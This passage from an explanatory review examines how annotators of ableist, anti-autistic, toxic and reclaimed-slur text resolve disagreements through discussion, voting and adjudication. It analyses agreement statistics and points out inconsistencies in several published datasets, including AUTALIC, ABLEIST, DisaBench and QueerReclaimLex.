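The guidelines caused some of the disagreement. Annotators disagreed about whether the r-word was "ableist" or "anti-autistic", and the round 3 guidelines listed it, "insane" and "moron" under both labels. The right label depended on whom the slur was aimed at, which a single sentence often doesn't show.

### What discussion changed

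The annotators' feedback changed the definitions as well as the list of labels. At first, "implicitly ableist" meant medical descriptions of autism. The researchers later moved that definition to "implicitly anti-autistic" and used "implicitly ableist" for condescension, treating disabled people as children, and praising them as inspiring. They also added a glossary that the annotators could update, because the fixed definitions and examples had not covered enough cases.

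Discussion changed individual labels too. The label for a sentence about young autistic children's "atypical response to the expression of fear" changed from implicitly to explicitly ableist after the annotators discussed neuronormativity, the belief that there is a normal brain from which autistic people deviate. One annotator stressed the need to go back and alter earlier labels, which the researchers had not expected annotators to want once a task was finished. Discussion can therefore add work, because if annotators learn as they go, their first and last labels follow different standards unless the earlier ones are revised.

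Some of the changes may have had more to do with being in a group. Half of the annotators had labelled certain sentences in round 3 as ableist but not anti-autistic. When the group relabelled these sentences, it used only "explicitly anti-autistic". Annotators also felt less confident calling a sentence "not ableist" in a group, and chose "unrelated" instead. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, the dissertation that includes the same study, reports that the group ended up using only the labels "anti-autistic" and "unrelated".

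The other annotators may have persuaded them with good arguments. But they may also have hesitated to call a sentence harmless in front of neurodivergent colleagues who could find it hurtful. The final scheme doesn't show any such hesitation, because it treats "unrelated" and "not ableist" as the same answer.

### Whether discussion raised the agreement

The paper's abstract attributes the rise in agreement to the changes in the labels, then suggests that group discussion and feedback are likely to raise agreement in other difficult tasks, which goes further than the evidence. Discussion may have produced a clearer scheme that a new team could use without meeting. It may also have taught these six annotators how the others thought, and a new team would have to learn that for itself. Practice alone could also have raised agreement. The scores cannot separate these effects because the labels,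 the sentences, the groupings and the annotators' experience all changed between rounds.

Having fewer labels also makes agreement easier. Two people who both find "atypical" ableist will agree on a two-way label, but may disagree on whether it is implicitly or explicitly ableist. Rizvi and colleagues partly allowed for this by converting the labels from every round to two categories before comparing the scores. The categories are "anti-autistic" or not in the published article, and "ableist" or not in the preprint of *From Granular Grief to Binary Belief*.

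The difference could matter a good deal in round 3. Suppose Ana and Ben label 100 sentences and find the same 40 demeaning. They both call 20 of these anti-autistic. On the other 20, one of them says "anti-autistic" and the other "ableist", with each choosing "anti-autistic" ten times. If the categories are "ableist" or not, they agree on everything and kappa is 1. If the categories are "anti-autistic" or not, they agree on 80 sentences and each marks 30. Chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58, so kappa is

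(0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

The annotators actually had this dispute, over the r-word. Under the published rule, the conversion alone might explain why round 3 was hardly better than round 2.

The jump from −0.3 to 0.2 is also hard to interpret. After conversion, the new "unrelated" label counts as "not ableist", so it could raise the score only by changing how annotators labelled sentences they had previously called ableist. Two people puzzled by the same sentence might have guessed differently in round 1, but in round 2 both could choose "unrelated" and count as agreeing. That would improve the scheme, though chance may also have contributed. The paper does not give the number of sentences in each round. With 50 sentences, a pair whose underlying kappa was 0.2 could easily score anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5.

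Chance could also explain part of the finding that agreement improved most among the annotators who had disagreed most. Some pairs score badly in a round because they happen to get awkward sentences, and they will tend to do better on the next set even if nothing else changes. But the study's low-scoring pairs scored low fairly consistently, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

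Rizvi and colleagues conclude that focusing on one group, autistic people, contributed to large improvements in agreement. Yet agreement barely changed in round 3, when they first separated anti-autistic language from other ableism. It rose in round 4, when they dropped both the general "ableist" labels and the distinction between implicit and explicit, so either change could have produced the gain.

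The paired comparisons are better evidence that the task itself matters. By round 6 the annotators had had the most practice and discussion, but they agreed less than in round 4, and comparing sentences took twice as long as labelling them on a scale. The format may be the reason. If seven in ten sentences are harmless, about half of all random pairs contain nothing ableist, and an annotator who has to choose one can only guess.

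Two other projects make it doubtful that a short list of labels or discussion is the main reason annotators agree. AUTALIC's annotators had a similarly simple scheme and could also see the surrounding sentences, but the kappas of their three teams averaged only 0.21. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, a group with detailed written criteria reached 0.78 without discussion. These comparisons are loose because the texts were different. The r-word was one of only three search terms for the pool of 11,596 sentences, while Rizvi and colleagues found it in 25 of AUTALIC's 2,400. This difference matters because annotators can easily agree on slurs once they have decided how to label them.

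A better test would be to have new annotators who had never met use the final scheme to label the same sentences as the original six. If they agreed just as often, the written scheme would explain most of the agreement. Controlled experiments on deliberation come closer to this test because they keep the task fixed.

### What the two-way label gave up

The examples in the guidelines show what annotators can no longer record under the final scheme. The last column shows the round 3 labels under the annotators' proposed scheme.

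| Example | Round 3 label | Two-way label |
|---|---|---|
| "She is confined to a wheelchair" | Implicitly ableist | Not anti-autistic |
| "I am autistic" | Not ableist | Not anti-autistic |
| "You mean a walk won't cure an abscess in her mouth?" | Needs more context | Not anti-autistic |
| "I am so proud of my autistic son for baking this cake" | Implicitly anti-autistic | Anti-autistic |
| "That's so autistic", as an insult | Explicitly anti-autistic | Anti-autistic |

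A classifier trained on the two-way labels would learn to treat the proud parent the same way as the person using "autistic" as an insult, though a moderator might well want to remove only the insult. Carla also couldn't record her doubt about the train sentence under this scheme. She would have to label it "not anti-autistic", as if she were sure it was harmless.

Rizvi and colleagues warn that sentences with an unclear tone will count as "not anti-autistic" even when they seem implicitly ableist, and that a reclaimed slur may count as anti-autistic if the annotator cannot tell who is speaking. Losing the "needs more context" label is probably the most serious problem. Missing context affected more than half of the difficult sentences, so some of the agreement under a two-way scheme will come from annotators marking sentences they can't judge as "not anti-autistic".

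A project can merge detailed labels later, as the researchers did to compare their rounds, but it cannot recover distinctions that nobody recorded. This is a good reason to collect at least a separate "needs more context" label, even if the final dataset has only two categories. However, detailed labels take more time, and annotators may answer the main question less well if they are also struggling with distinctions they find artificial. The lower scores in the early rounds are consistent with this, though they could have many other causes.

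Nobody yet knows whether autistic people in general would want to keep the distinction between implicit and explicit language. Rizvi and colleagues call for research on this, since their annotators' preferences may not match the community's. Even the annotators tended to prefer more than two labels when they worked alone, and their preference for two emerged in the group sessions.

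## Two autistic annotators who settled disputed sentences by discussion

The six annotators discussed sentences mainly to find out what was wrong with the labels. In two other projects, members of the same research group used discussion to decide the labels. In each project, two autistic people relabeled sentences from AUTALIC, and the researchers treated the pair's agreed labels as the ground truth. Because there were only two annotators, how they handled disagreements had a large effect on the result.

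### What the annotators did

For *Beyond Keywords*, published in May 2025, two graduate students who identify as autistic labelled randomly selected sentences. When they disagreed, the researchers facilitated group discussions to reach a consensus. The ground truth included only sentences with full agreement, 283 in total. The students also explained 52 of these labels in writing, and the researchers compared their explanations with those of four small language models.

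Rizvi and colleagues changed the procedure for *Algorithmic Fragility* in 2026. Two autistic adults separately labelled 100 randomly selected sentences as anti-autistic or not and justified their answers. They disagreed on 52, and the researchers kept only those. The annotators then held a structured discussion and recorded the labels they agreed on and their reasons. The researchers still used AUTALIC's psychometrically weighted labels for most of the study. They used the agreed labels for a closer comparison of human and model reasoning on 15 of the 52 sentences.

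### Why two people discuss instead of voting

With two annotators, every disagreement is a tie. A project could settle ties with a fixed rule, but here the choice of rule would matter more than the annotators' judgment. All 52 disputed sentences would be labeled ableist if one annotator's vote were enough, and none would be if both had to agree. The share of sentences labeled ableist in the sample would therefore differ by 52 percentage points between the two rules.

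A third annotator could break the ties, but that person's label would then decide every disputed sentence. If the third annotator were not autistic, an outsider would be making those decisions. A third autistic annotator would keep them within the community, but nobody would have to hear the reasons for the other view.

Rizvi and colleagues regard annotators as "expert informants on their own community", which makes their reasons as important as their verdicts. The reasons show what standard the annotators applied, which a label alone would not. In one example from *Beyond Keywords*, the writer claims to be "very low on the scale" and therefore "basically normal". The human annotators considered this ableist because it treats being less autistic as being more normal.

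Rizvi and colleagues discuss an example about Autism Speaks, a charity that many autistic activists oppose. Suppose the only two annotators, Ana and Ben, have to label an invented sentence, "I'm giving my birthday money to Autism Speaks this year." Ben sees a generous gift and labels it not ableist. Ana labels it ableist because she remembers the charity's 2009 film *I Am Autism*, in which a menacing voice speaks as autism and threatens to bankrupt families and end marriages. If they discuss the sentence, Ana can tell Ben about the film.

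Once Ana tells Ben about the film, they no longer disagree about what the charity has done. But they still have to decide whether the sentence demeans autistic people even though its writer may not know about the film. Ben might accept that the label should depend on the effect of supporting the charity, or Ana might accept that a donor who didn't know about the film has not demeaned anyone. The remaining question is how to define ableism, and two autistic people can answer it differently.

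The two autistic annotators still differed on 3 of the 15 sentences after their discussion, and some sentences ended without a label. An AUTALIC sentence from the same group's work on language models shows how this could happen even when both people know all the relevant facts. The writer asks, "Is that an aspie thing that it bothers me this much". "Aspie" comes from Asperger's syndrome, a former diagnosis that clinicians now include under autism. Some autistic people use the word for themselves. Others object to it, partly because of "Aspie supremacy", the belief that people with Asperger's are intellectually superior to other autistic people.

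Ana and Ben could both know this history and agree that the writer is probably autistic. Ana could still think the word ranks autistic people whatever the writer intends, while Ben thinks people are entitled to choose what they call themselves. Further discussion would not give either of them any new facts. They could record that they disagree, or one of them could give way so that the sentence gets a label.

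### The method behind the discussion

Rizvi and colleagues adapted their discussion from Consensual Qualitative Research, a method for analysing interviews. The psychologists Clara Hill, Barbara Thompson and Elizabeth Nutt Williams set it out in *A Guide to Conducting Consensual Qualitative Research* (1997). A team might use it to interview a dozen therapists about misunderstandings with clients and work out what their experiences have in common. Hill, Knox and colleagues (2005), in *Consensual Qualitative Research*, reviewed 27 studies that had used the method and revised some of the advice. The analysis works roughly as follows:

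1. Each team member reads the first few interviews alone and divides them into topics. The team then compares the results and discusses them until everyone agrees.
2. The team summarises what each interviewee said about each topic, staying close to the interviewee's own words. Members again work alone first and then argue their way to an agreed wording.
3. An auditor from outside the team checks the topics and summaries against the interviews and suggests changes. The team looks for evidence in the transcripts before accepting them.
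4. The team compares the summaries across all the interviews and groups them into categories. It records whether each category applies to nearly all the interviewees, to more than half or to only a few, and the auditor checks the categories too.

In the 1997 version, the team also held back at least two interviews and later tested whether they fitted the categories. Of the 27 studies, 15 made this kind of check and none reported a substantial change, so Hill and colleagues decided it was unnecessary.

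The auditor's role is to limit groupthink, in which a team talks itself into a view that nobody has properly challenged. Hill and colleagues also recommend at least three people on the main team and suggest taking turns to speak first so that a dominant member does not set the direction. They advise researchers to watch for people who give in too quickly or cling to an opinion without evidence. In settings where students feel obliged to defer to professors, everyone on the team should have similar status.

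The labelling study used some parts of this method and left out others.

| Part of the method | What the labelling study reports |
|---|---|
| People judge alone first | Both annotators labelled and justified sentences separately |
| The team discusses until it agrees | The annotators discussed disputed sentences, but still differed on 3 of 15 |
| At least three people take part | Two annotators |
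| An outside auditor checks the work | No auditor |
| Team members disclose their biases | No disclosure by the annotators |
| The team compares all the cases | Three language models sorted the annotators' reasons into categories |

"Adapted from" is therefore accurate. Two annotators are fewer than Hill and colleagues recommend, although some of the 27 studies also had main teams of two. The lack of an auditor is more serious, because no third person is there to notice if one annotator keeps deferring to the other.

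In Consensual Qualitative Research, an auditor only makes suggestions and the team decides what to do with them, so an outsider in this role would not settle the community's disagreements as a tie-breaker would. An auditor could point out, for example, that the pair had labelled one sentence containing "high functioning" ableist and a very similar one harmless, which would require no authority over what counts as ableism. The auditor could also be another autistic person.

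The comparison across cases differs even more from Consensual Qualitative Research, in which the categories come from what the interviewees said. Here, three language models created categories from sentences that other models had rewritten in an "autistic" or "non-autistic" voice, then applied those categories to the annotators' reasons. Rizvi and colleagues warn that biases in the models' training data could affect this analysis. They also had the models write down their assumptions about autism before starting the analysis, although the original method asks this of the people who make the judgments.

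An interview team that disagrees about a remark can return to a long transcript or listen to the recording for the speaker's tone. The two annotators had only the disputed sentence and sometimes the sentences around it, which may not show who is speaking.

Hill and colleagues also assume that people construct several equally valid versions of the truth, whereas with a ground-truth label every other answer is an error. This difference is smaller than it looks, because an interview team also has to publish one set of findings. But the team includes quotations, so readers can dispute its interpretation. The two annotators' written reasons let people who use the labels dispute them in a similar way, as long as they read the reasons.

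Even in psychology, researchers know little about how these discussions go. Hill and colleagues found that only one of the 27 studies had examined the process. Its researchers listened to recordings of the team's meetings and concluded that everyone had voiced opinions and that the discussion was fair. Borrowing the method therefore does not show that a particular discussion went well.

### How often the pair disagreed

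The two annotators agreed on only 48 of the 100 sentences. A random sample of this size has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so they would very probably have disagreed on at least 40% of AUTALIC. Rizvi and colleagues report a kappa below 0.140. This is consistent with a calculation on all 100 sentences, because kappa cannot exceed about 0.18 with 48 agreements, however often each annotator answered "anti-autistic".

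The autistic pair disagreed nearly three times as often as an average pair of AUTALIC's original annotators. The original annotators worked in teams of three, which split on an estimated 660 of the 2,400 sentences. In a two-to-one split, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so an average pair disagreed on about 440 sentences, or 18%.

The pair disagreed more than the original annotators did, despite their shared experience. The original annotators chose "ableist" for only 14% of their answers, which left them few chances to disagree. In the pair, one person called each of the 52 disputed sentences anti-autistic, so they used that label in at least 52 of their 200 answers, or 26%. At least one of them therefore saw ableism much more often than the original annotators did, which may reflect knowledge the original annotators lacked, a lower threshold or both.

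Knowing which person said "anti-autistic" in each of the 52 disagreements would help to explain them. If it was the same person nearly every time, the two would differ mainly in their thresholds, and one conversation about where to draw the line might settle most of the sentences. If each said it about 26 times, that would suggest that they noticed different things in different sentences, or that many of their answers were close to guesses. Random error is a real possibility, as it was for the original annotators.

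The result shows that recruiting annotators from the community may leave a project with more disagreements to settle than before, though two people are too few to show how divided autistic people are in general.

### Keeping the easy half or the hard half

*Beyond Keywords* kept the sentences the annotators agreed on, while *Algorithmic Fragility* kept those they had disagreed on. Each choice makes it hard to tell how well a classifier would do on ordinary text.

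Suppose a classifier matches the annotators on 90% of the sentences they agree on immediately and on 50% of those they have to discuss, which is no better than a coin toss. The same classifier would score 90% on a test made only of agreed sentences, 50% on one made only of disputed sentences, and 69% on the original random sample, which had 48 agreed and 52 disputed sentences.

It is also unclear how many sentences *Beyond Keywords* left out, because "full agreement" could mean agreement before or after the discussions. If the students disagreed as often as the 2026 pair and the researchers kept only sentences with matching first labels, they would have needed about 590 sentences to end up with 283. They would have dropped more than 300, and the discussions would have added nothing to the final set. At the same rate of disagreement, if discussion settled four in five disputes, as it did in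 the 15 sentences from 2026, and the researchers kept the settled sentences too, they would have needed only about 315 and dropped about 30.

On a test made only of disputed sentences that the pair later settled, their average accuracy before discussion was exactly 50%, whichever labels they finally chose. For each sentence, one of them had first given the label that became the ground truth and the other had given the opposite. A language model that scores 50% on these sentences therefore does as well as the average of the two autistic annotators working alone, so a low score cannot by itself show that the model lacks an autistic person's knowledge.

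More usefully, the first labels could show how much each annotator influenced the result. If each annotator's first label was kept for about half of the disputed sentences, both probably had influence. If one annotator's label was kept for nearly all of them, the "consensus" would be close to one person's opinion. That person might have had the better arguments, so the written reasons would still matter.

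### Numbers that do not fit together

The two papers seem to describe the same sets of sentences differently. *Beyond Keywords* takes its 52 sentences with written reasons from those the annotators agreed on, while *Algorithmic Fragility* describes the 52 as the sentences they disagreed on. Both descriptions could be true if the matching number is a coincidence, or if *Beyond Keywords*, the earlier paper, counts disputed sentences as agreed once the annotators had settled them.

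Two papers also describe the 283 sentences differently. *Beyond Keywords* presents them as the set that the two autistic students validated. In 2026, Rizvi and colleagues used 283 sentences as examples for language models, but described them as "psychometrically stratified", meaning that the researchers had sorted them by the annotators' psychological test results. *Beyond Keywords* also had separate sets chosen this way, with 284 sentences each, so the later description may have mixed up two sets of nearly the same size. Anyone who wants to use the 283 labels as the judgment of autistic people would need to know which set they have.

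It is also unclear whether the 2026 pair discussed all 52 sentences. Rizvi and colleagues write that the annotators discussed sentences with "high disagreements". But two people giving yes-or-no labels either agree or disagree, so some of their disagreements have no obvious way to be higher than others.

The researchers chose 15 of the 52 sentences, five each from the highest, median and lowest levels of agreement, with kappas of 0.818, 0.636 and 0.455. These kappas are hard to explain. They cannot measure agreement between the two annotators' first labels, because the annotators disagreed on all 52 sentences, and kappa can never be above 0 when there is no observed agreement.

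The three values equal 9/11, 7/11 and 5/11. If chance agreement is one half, the kappa formula gives these values when 10, 9 or 8 of 11 labels match. For 10 matches, kappa is (10/11 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/2) = 9/11. The figures may therefore describe how well a larger group of labels agreed on each sentence. The study tested ten language models, so the 11 labels could be theirs plus one human label, but this is only a guess.

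The uncertainty matters because these 15 sentences support one of the paper's main claims. In their abstract, Rizvi and colleagues write that insider knowledge "produces systematic label reversals relative to LLM classifications". The annotators still differed on three sentences, so a model could contradict an agreed label on at most 12, and would do so on about six by answering at random. The researchers had also selected sentences on which two autistic people disagreed, so any single label was likely to be controversial. In their limitations section, they call the results exploratory, which fits the evidence better than "systematic".

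## Voting first and discussing only the disputed items

When two annotators disagree there is no majority, but three usually produce one. A team can treat the majority label as provisional and discuss only the items where somebody still objects. In *Introducing CAD*, Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) had experts settle abuse labels as a group. Voting first leaves a team much less to discuss, but some outvoted annotators will never explain their view.

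### A provisional majority that anyone can challenge

For *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, annotators listened to 1,954 English and Spanish clips, each two to eight seconds long, and judged whether they contained toxic language. Three people worked on each language, in three stages:

1. Each annotator answered "Yes", "No" or "Cannot say" alone.
2. The researchers worked out the majority label for every clip. Each annotator went through these labels alone and flagged any they disagreed with. Clips with three different answers went to discussion automatically, and unflagged clips kept the majority label.
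3. The annotators for each language met. Whoever had flagged a clip explained why, and then the group discussed it.

When the objector speaks first, the others hear the case against the majority label before they start defending it. Everyone also knows who objected, which could discourage a junior member of the team. The first answers were not fully independent, because the annotators met often during that stage to discuss problem cases and refine the guidelines.

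| Outcome for toxicity | Share of clips | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| All three annotators agreed at first | 66% | 1,290 |
| Two of the three agreed at first | 32% | 625 |
| All three gave different answers | 2% | 40 |
| The group discussed the clip | 7% | 135 |
| Final label "Cannot say" | 2% | 40 |
| Final label "No consensus" | 0.4% | 8 |

The discussed clips include the 40 or so without a majority, so annotators challenged roughly 95 others. If nearly all of these were two-to-one splits, the outvoted annotator didn't challenge the majority label about five times out of six. Some had probably noticed their own mistake, while others may have still disagreed but thought the clip wasn't worth a meeting, especially after labelling about 950 clips.

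The researchers do not report how many labels changed in discussion, but it cannot be more than 7% of the total, so at least 93% of the final labels are ordinary majority votes. At five minutes a clip, discussing all 665 or so contested clips would take about 55 hours of meetings, compared with about 11 hours for the 135 that the groups discussed.

The same annotators also recorded which social groups each clip mentioned. They disagreed about as often at first, but discussion settled the disputes on all but one clip. Many disputes were about whether a nationality or a language community counts as a "racial or ethnic group", which a team can settle by adopting a rule. A rule cannot establish whether a speaker was joking or recover words that nobody can hear, and the annotators failed to agree on the transcripts of seven clips.

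### Why "No consensus" and "Cannot say" are different labels

Annotators should choose "Cannot say" when they lack the information to decide, and "No consensus" when they continue to disagree. If Ana, Ben and Carla all think the train sentence is ableist only if the brother isn't autistic, they should choose "Cannot say", because they don't know whether he is. If Ana thinks the sentence is demeaning either way and Carla does not, they should choose "No consensus".

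The researchers think the short clips inflated the number of "Cannot say" labels. Longer recordings would probably settle many of these cases but would help less with disputes about what counts as toxic. With a single "unclear" label, anyone trying to improve the dataset could not tell which problem a clip has.

In practice the annotators found the line hard to draw. One Spanish clip contains the words "if I defeat him and kill him, then you will be our servants", which closely match Goliath's challenge in the Bible. The group could not agree whether reading out such a passage is toxic, and recorded "No consensus". Another clip, in which the speaker demands that the wicked people of Gibeah be handed over to be killed, is also biblical, but the group labelled it toxic. The paper is inconsistent about a third clip, in which somebody creates a "monster" in the Middle East. According to the text,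 the group reached no consensus because nobody could tell what the monster was, but the list of examples gives the label as "Yes". Since the stated reason is missing context, "Cannot say" would fit better than either.

The researchers kept these 48 clips separate, so they could check how classifiers label clips that people could not decide on. Two of the four classifiers labeled none of them toxic. The other two, including one that only matches words on a list, flagged some, and the researchers counted every flag as a false positive. This treats an undecided clip as harmless, much as AUTALIC did when it merged "needs more context" with "not ableist".

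### Who was there to object

The annotators were six of the paper's authors. Three described themselves as men, two as women and one as nonbinary, and they gave their ethnicities as White, Hispanic, both, or Middle Eastern. None described themselves as Black, although the clips mention Black people. The clips also mention gay people, Muslims, Jews and many other groups, but the paper does not give the annotators' sexuality or religion.

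Some annotators therefore belonged to some of the groups mentioned, but the project did not match people to clips. This limits the value of the right to object, because annotators can flag only the problems they notice. The project also told annotators not to guess who was speaking, so they usually answered "Cannot say" when a clip contained a word that may have been reclaimed. A Black annotator who recognised the usage would have had to follow the same rule.

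### Discussion as training for people who then label alone

In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) held their discussions earlier, mainly to give three annotators a shared standard. They had six language models write 2,820 conversations in which two hiring managers discuss a candidate, such as a blind teacher. Annotators checked each conversation for eight kinds of harm, including "infantilization", which portrays disabled people as less capable or independent, and "technoableism", which treats technology as a way to fix a disability.

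Annotators answered yes or no for each harm. For every yes, they had to copy out the words that showed the harm and justify the label, which gave their colleagues something specific to dispute. They did not have to explain a no, so if an annotator missed a harm, colleagues had no reasoning to check.

Four experts with lived experience of disability, two of whom had faced ableism in India, helped Phutane and colleagues refine the definitions. Each expert labelled five conversations and discussed them with the researchers. The experts sometimes found several harms in one sentence, which influenced how the researchers labelled later. Three of the authors, not the experts, made the gold-standard labels, which the study treated as correct. The account of the annotation describes the experts' experience of disability but not the authors' own.

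The authors labelled 20 conversations separately, discussed their disagreements, and repeated this twice with new conversations. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.366 to 0.655 and then to 0.71. These scores come from labels made before each discussion, so the rise is fairly good evidence that they were learning to apply the definitions in the same way. Agreement measured after a discussion would be much weaker evidence, since people can agree on an item only because one of them gave way.

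The improvement was uneven across the eight harms, as these four examples show.

| Harm | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhumanization (crediting people with extraordinary abilities because of their identity) | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Infantilization | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Anticipated ableism (worrying that others will react badly to the disability) | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Technoableism | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

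The fall in alpha for technoableism could easily be due to chance. More than nine in ten of the generated conversations contained technoableism, so a set of 20 might include only one or two without it, and a single disagreement about one of those would change alpha a lot.

After these three rounds, the authors mostly worked alone. Two of them split another 100 conversations, with both labelling only six, and one author labelled five more. As a result, 99 of the 165 gold-standard conversations have labels from only one person. On the six that two authors labelled, they disagreed about 6 of 48 labels. At that rate, a second author would have disagreed with about 99 of the 792 single-author labels, though six conversations are too few for a firm estimate. Phutane and colleagues used mainly these single-author labels to choose the language model that labelled the remaining 2,655 conversations.

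### Sorting disagreements instead of settling them

In the ToxiREX review of 47 Reddit comments, Schouten and colleagues had annotators work out why their answers differed and sort each disagreement into one of five categories. Each annotator had chosen what they saw as a comment's main toxic implication, so their answers were not always about the same one.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
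| Error | Somebody made a mistake | An annotator ticks the wrong answer |
| Orthogonal | The different answers are all correct | One annotator records that Belgian police behaved badly, another that they behaved badly compared with protesters |
| Conditional | The difference follows from an earlier answer | Annotators who chose different targets then describe different groups |
| Subjective | The annotators read the comment differently but accept each other's readings as valid | A comment attacks either the Republican Party or only its far-right Trump supporters |
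| Disjunct | None of the above, usually because somebody rejects another's reading | A comment either wishes harm on two rival groups or predicts that both will behave badly |

The examples of errors and conditional disagreements are invented, and the other examples come from the dataset. Each annotator first corrected their own mistakes and chose a category for every remaining difference. The group then settled the categories, partly by majority vote and partly by discussion. Finally, they turned each person's answers into one sentence about the comment and compared the sentences, which sometimes led them to change a category.

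The review brought agreement to at least 72% on every question, counting compatible readings as agreement. Real differences of perspective affected at most 19% of comments on any question.

Agreement was lower when the answers were combined. The three annotators' complete statements matched on only 2 of 47 comments (4%). After corrections, and with compatible statements counted as agreement, the figure was 43%. The annotators can agree on most parts of a statement and still disagree about what the comment implies, because each may differ on a different part.

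Annotators corrected their own mistakes, so nobody had to accept a colleague's claim that their answer was wrong. The vote on categories is a weaker safeguard, because two annotators who consider all three answers compatible can outvote a third who sees a real conflict, and that conflict is then left out of the count.

The reviewers were three researchers whose native languages were Dutch, Persian and Russian. Two had never been the target of toxic language, and the third did not answer that question. Their "subjective" category covers the readings they thought of and found reasonable. Someone from a targeted group might have added another reading, or recognised that one all three had accepted was an error.

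For the detailed questions, Schouten and colleagues kept the individual answers and scored language models against those, so no annotator had to give up an unusual reading. Anyone who needs one label per comment still has to choose how to combine the answers.

### What an objection can change

*DisaBench* (2026), a set of tests for disability-related harms in language models, shows how much can depend on one person when annotators don't discuss their disagreements. Two annotators judged each of 525 model responses harmful or safe and disagreed on 143. A fifth rater decided the disputed cases, calling 57 harmful and 86 safe, for an overall harmful rate of 23.6%. The rate would have been about 13% if responses counted as harmful only when both annotators said so, and 40% if one annotator was enough. The fifth rater's decisions could have put it anywhere in that range. When the annotators rated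 the prompts, they gave the highest scores to the harms closest to their own disability, so a different fifth rater might well have produced a different rate.

| Project | Who can challenge a label | What happens to an unresolved item |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* | Any annotator, after seeing the majority label | It stays in the dataset as "No consensus" |
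| *ABLEIST* | Any of three authors for 60 conversations, but nobody for the 99 with one annotator | The authors resolve it |
| ToxiREX | Each annotator can correct their own answers | The separate answers remain, with a reason for the difference |
| *DisaBench* | Nobody, once the fifth rater has decided | The fifth rater chooses a label |

The chance to challenge a majority would matter most to annotators like those outvoted in AUTALIC, who cast an estimated 480 lone "ableist" votes. If they had challenged one in six, as in the speech study, their teams would have discussed about 80 more sentences. Teammates would have heard what the objectors had noticed, and even if the objectors had persuaded no one, a "No consensus" label would have kept the sentences from counting as harmless.

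Discussing only the disputed items doesn't catch mistakes that all the annotators make. Ibrahim, Bessghaier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Keyword* with 1,000 Arabic posts containing a word for anxiety. The posts were not chosen for harmful language, but the labelling problem is similar. Two annotators sorted them by purpose, such as personal distress, political concern or humour, and agreed on 511. Two reviewers then checked the agreed posts as carefully as the disputed ones and changed 120 of the agreed labels, or 23.5%.

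Most of those changes came from one badly defined category. The guidelines mentioned news reports under both "not interpretable" and political concern, and 96 of the 120 changes involved posts that both annotators had called "not interpretable". The reviewers changed the labels on only 24 of the other 322 agreed posts, or about 7%. Disputed posts were harder to label consistently. When another annotator labelled a sample, their answers matched 75.5% of the labels recorded as verified consensus but only 43.6% of those recorded as adjudicated.

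A team with limited time is therefore right to start with the disputed items, but it should also check a sample of the agreed ones, especially in categories with unclear definitions. The speech annotators partly did this by reviewing every majority label, including the unanimous ones. But they were checking their own work, and three people who had all misunderstood a phrase would probably misunderstand it again.

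## Reclaimed slurs: community annotators who were not asked to agree

The speech annotators gave their unsettled clips a separate label. Researchers working on reclaimed slurs and queer slang have instead dropped such items, moved them into a private file or published every answer. Slurs are hard for community annotators to label because the right label often depends on who is speaking, and because not all members accept the word. Brontsema (2004), in *A Queer Revolution*, describes opponents of reclaiming a slur, who think the word can't be separated from the insult, and supporters, who think it can. *Queer NLP* (2026), a survey of language-technology research on queer people, finds that projects rarely involve them, so even small groups of community annotators are unusual in this field.

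### QueerReclaimLex: a definition, two annotators and 88 missing sentences

In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) built QueerReclaimLex, a dataset based on tweets by people who list non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They looked for tweets that seemed to use a slur harmlessly but that Detoxify, a popular toxicity classifier, had scored as highly toxic. They turned 109 of these tweets into templates by replacing the slur with a blank, then filled the blanks with eight slurs, ranging from "queer", which many people now use neutrally, to much harsher words. This would give 872 sentences if every slur fitted every template.

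The researchers recruited six transgender or non-binary annotators through the organisation Queer in AI. Each sentence had two annotators, who both judged it once as if its author belonged to the group the slur refers to (an in-group author) and once as if the author did not (an out-group author). They could answer "harmful", "not harmful" or "uncertain".

| | In-group author | Out-group author |
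|---|---|---|
| Sentences on which the pair agreed | 83% | 69.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Sentences labelled harmful | 15.5% | 82.4% |

The definition of harm accounts for part of the gap between 15.5% and 82.4%. It lists eleven grounds for calling a post harmful, and nine of them, including using a slur as an insult and stereotyping a minority, apply only to out-group authors. The other two, causing reasonable fear of injury and defending an oppressive system such as sexism, apply to everyone. Annotators who followed the definition literally would mark nearly every in-group sentence as harmless, and so would agree with each other. The actual annotators still marked some in-group sentences as harmful, more often when the author aimed the slur at somebody else.

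It was often odd to judge a sentence as if an out-group author had written it. For 464 sentences, both annotators thought the wording implied an in-group author. One template includes the words "some of us are actually really dumb", and to judge it as an outsider's, an annotator has to imagine someone falsely claiming to belong to the group. This may be one reason the pairs agreed less about out-group authors.

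The annotators may also have been outsiders to some of the groups that the slurs target. Four of the six answered a survey about themselves. All four identified with "queer", but only two with a slur for lesbians, two with the f-word (here, a slur for gay men) and one with a slur for transgender people. "Gender-queer" is a broad category, and someone in it may not belong to every group that the eight words insult.

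Dorn and colleagues do not report that annotators discussed their disagreements. They removed 88 of the 872 sentences that one annotator had called harmful and the other not harmful. This would leave 784, but they tested language models on 752 sentences with an in-group author and 641 with an out-group author, so they must have removed others too. The annotator pairs had agreed on about 724 and 606 sentences, respectively. The paper does not explain the counts, but the researchers seem to have kept mainly the agreed sentences, plus some on which one annotator was unsure.

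The main finding holds despite the missing sentences. If the published percentages describe the 752 and 641 sentences, and every missing judgment went against the pattern, the share of harmful sentences would still be about 27% for in-group authors and 61% for out-group authors.

Most of the disagreements were also milder than those over the 88 sentences. The pairs differed on roughly 414 judgments across the two versions. At most 176 of these were flat contradictions, which would require all 88 sentences to produce one in both versions. In the rest, one annotator had answered "uncertain". A short conversation seems most likely to help in these cases, because the more confident annotator may know something that the other does not.

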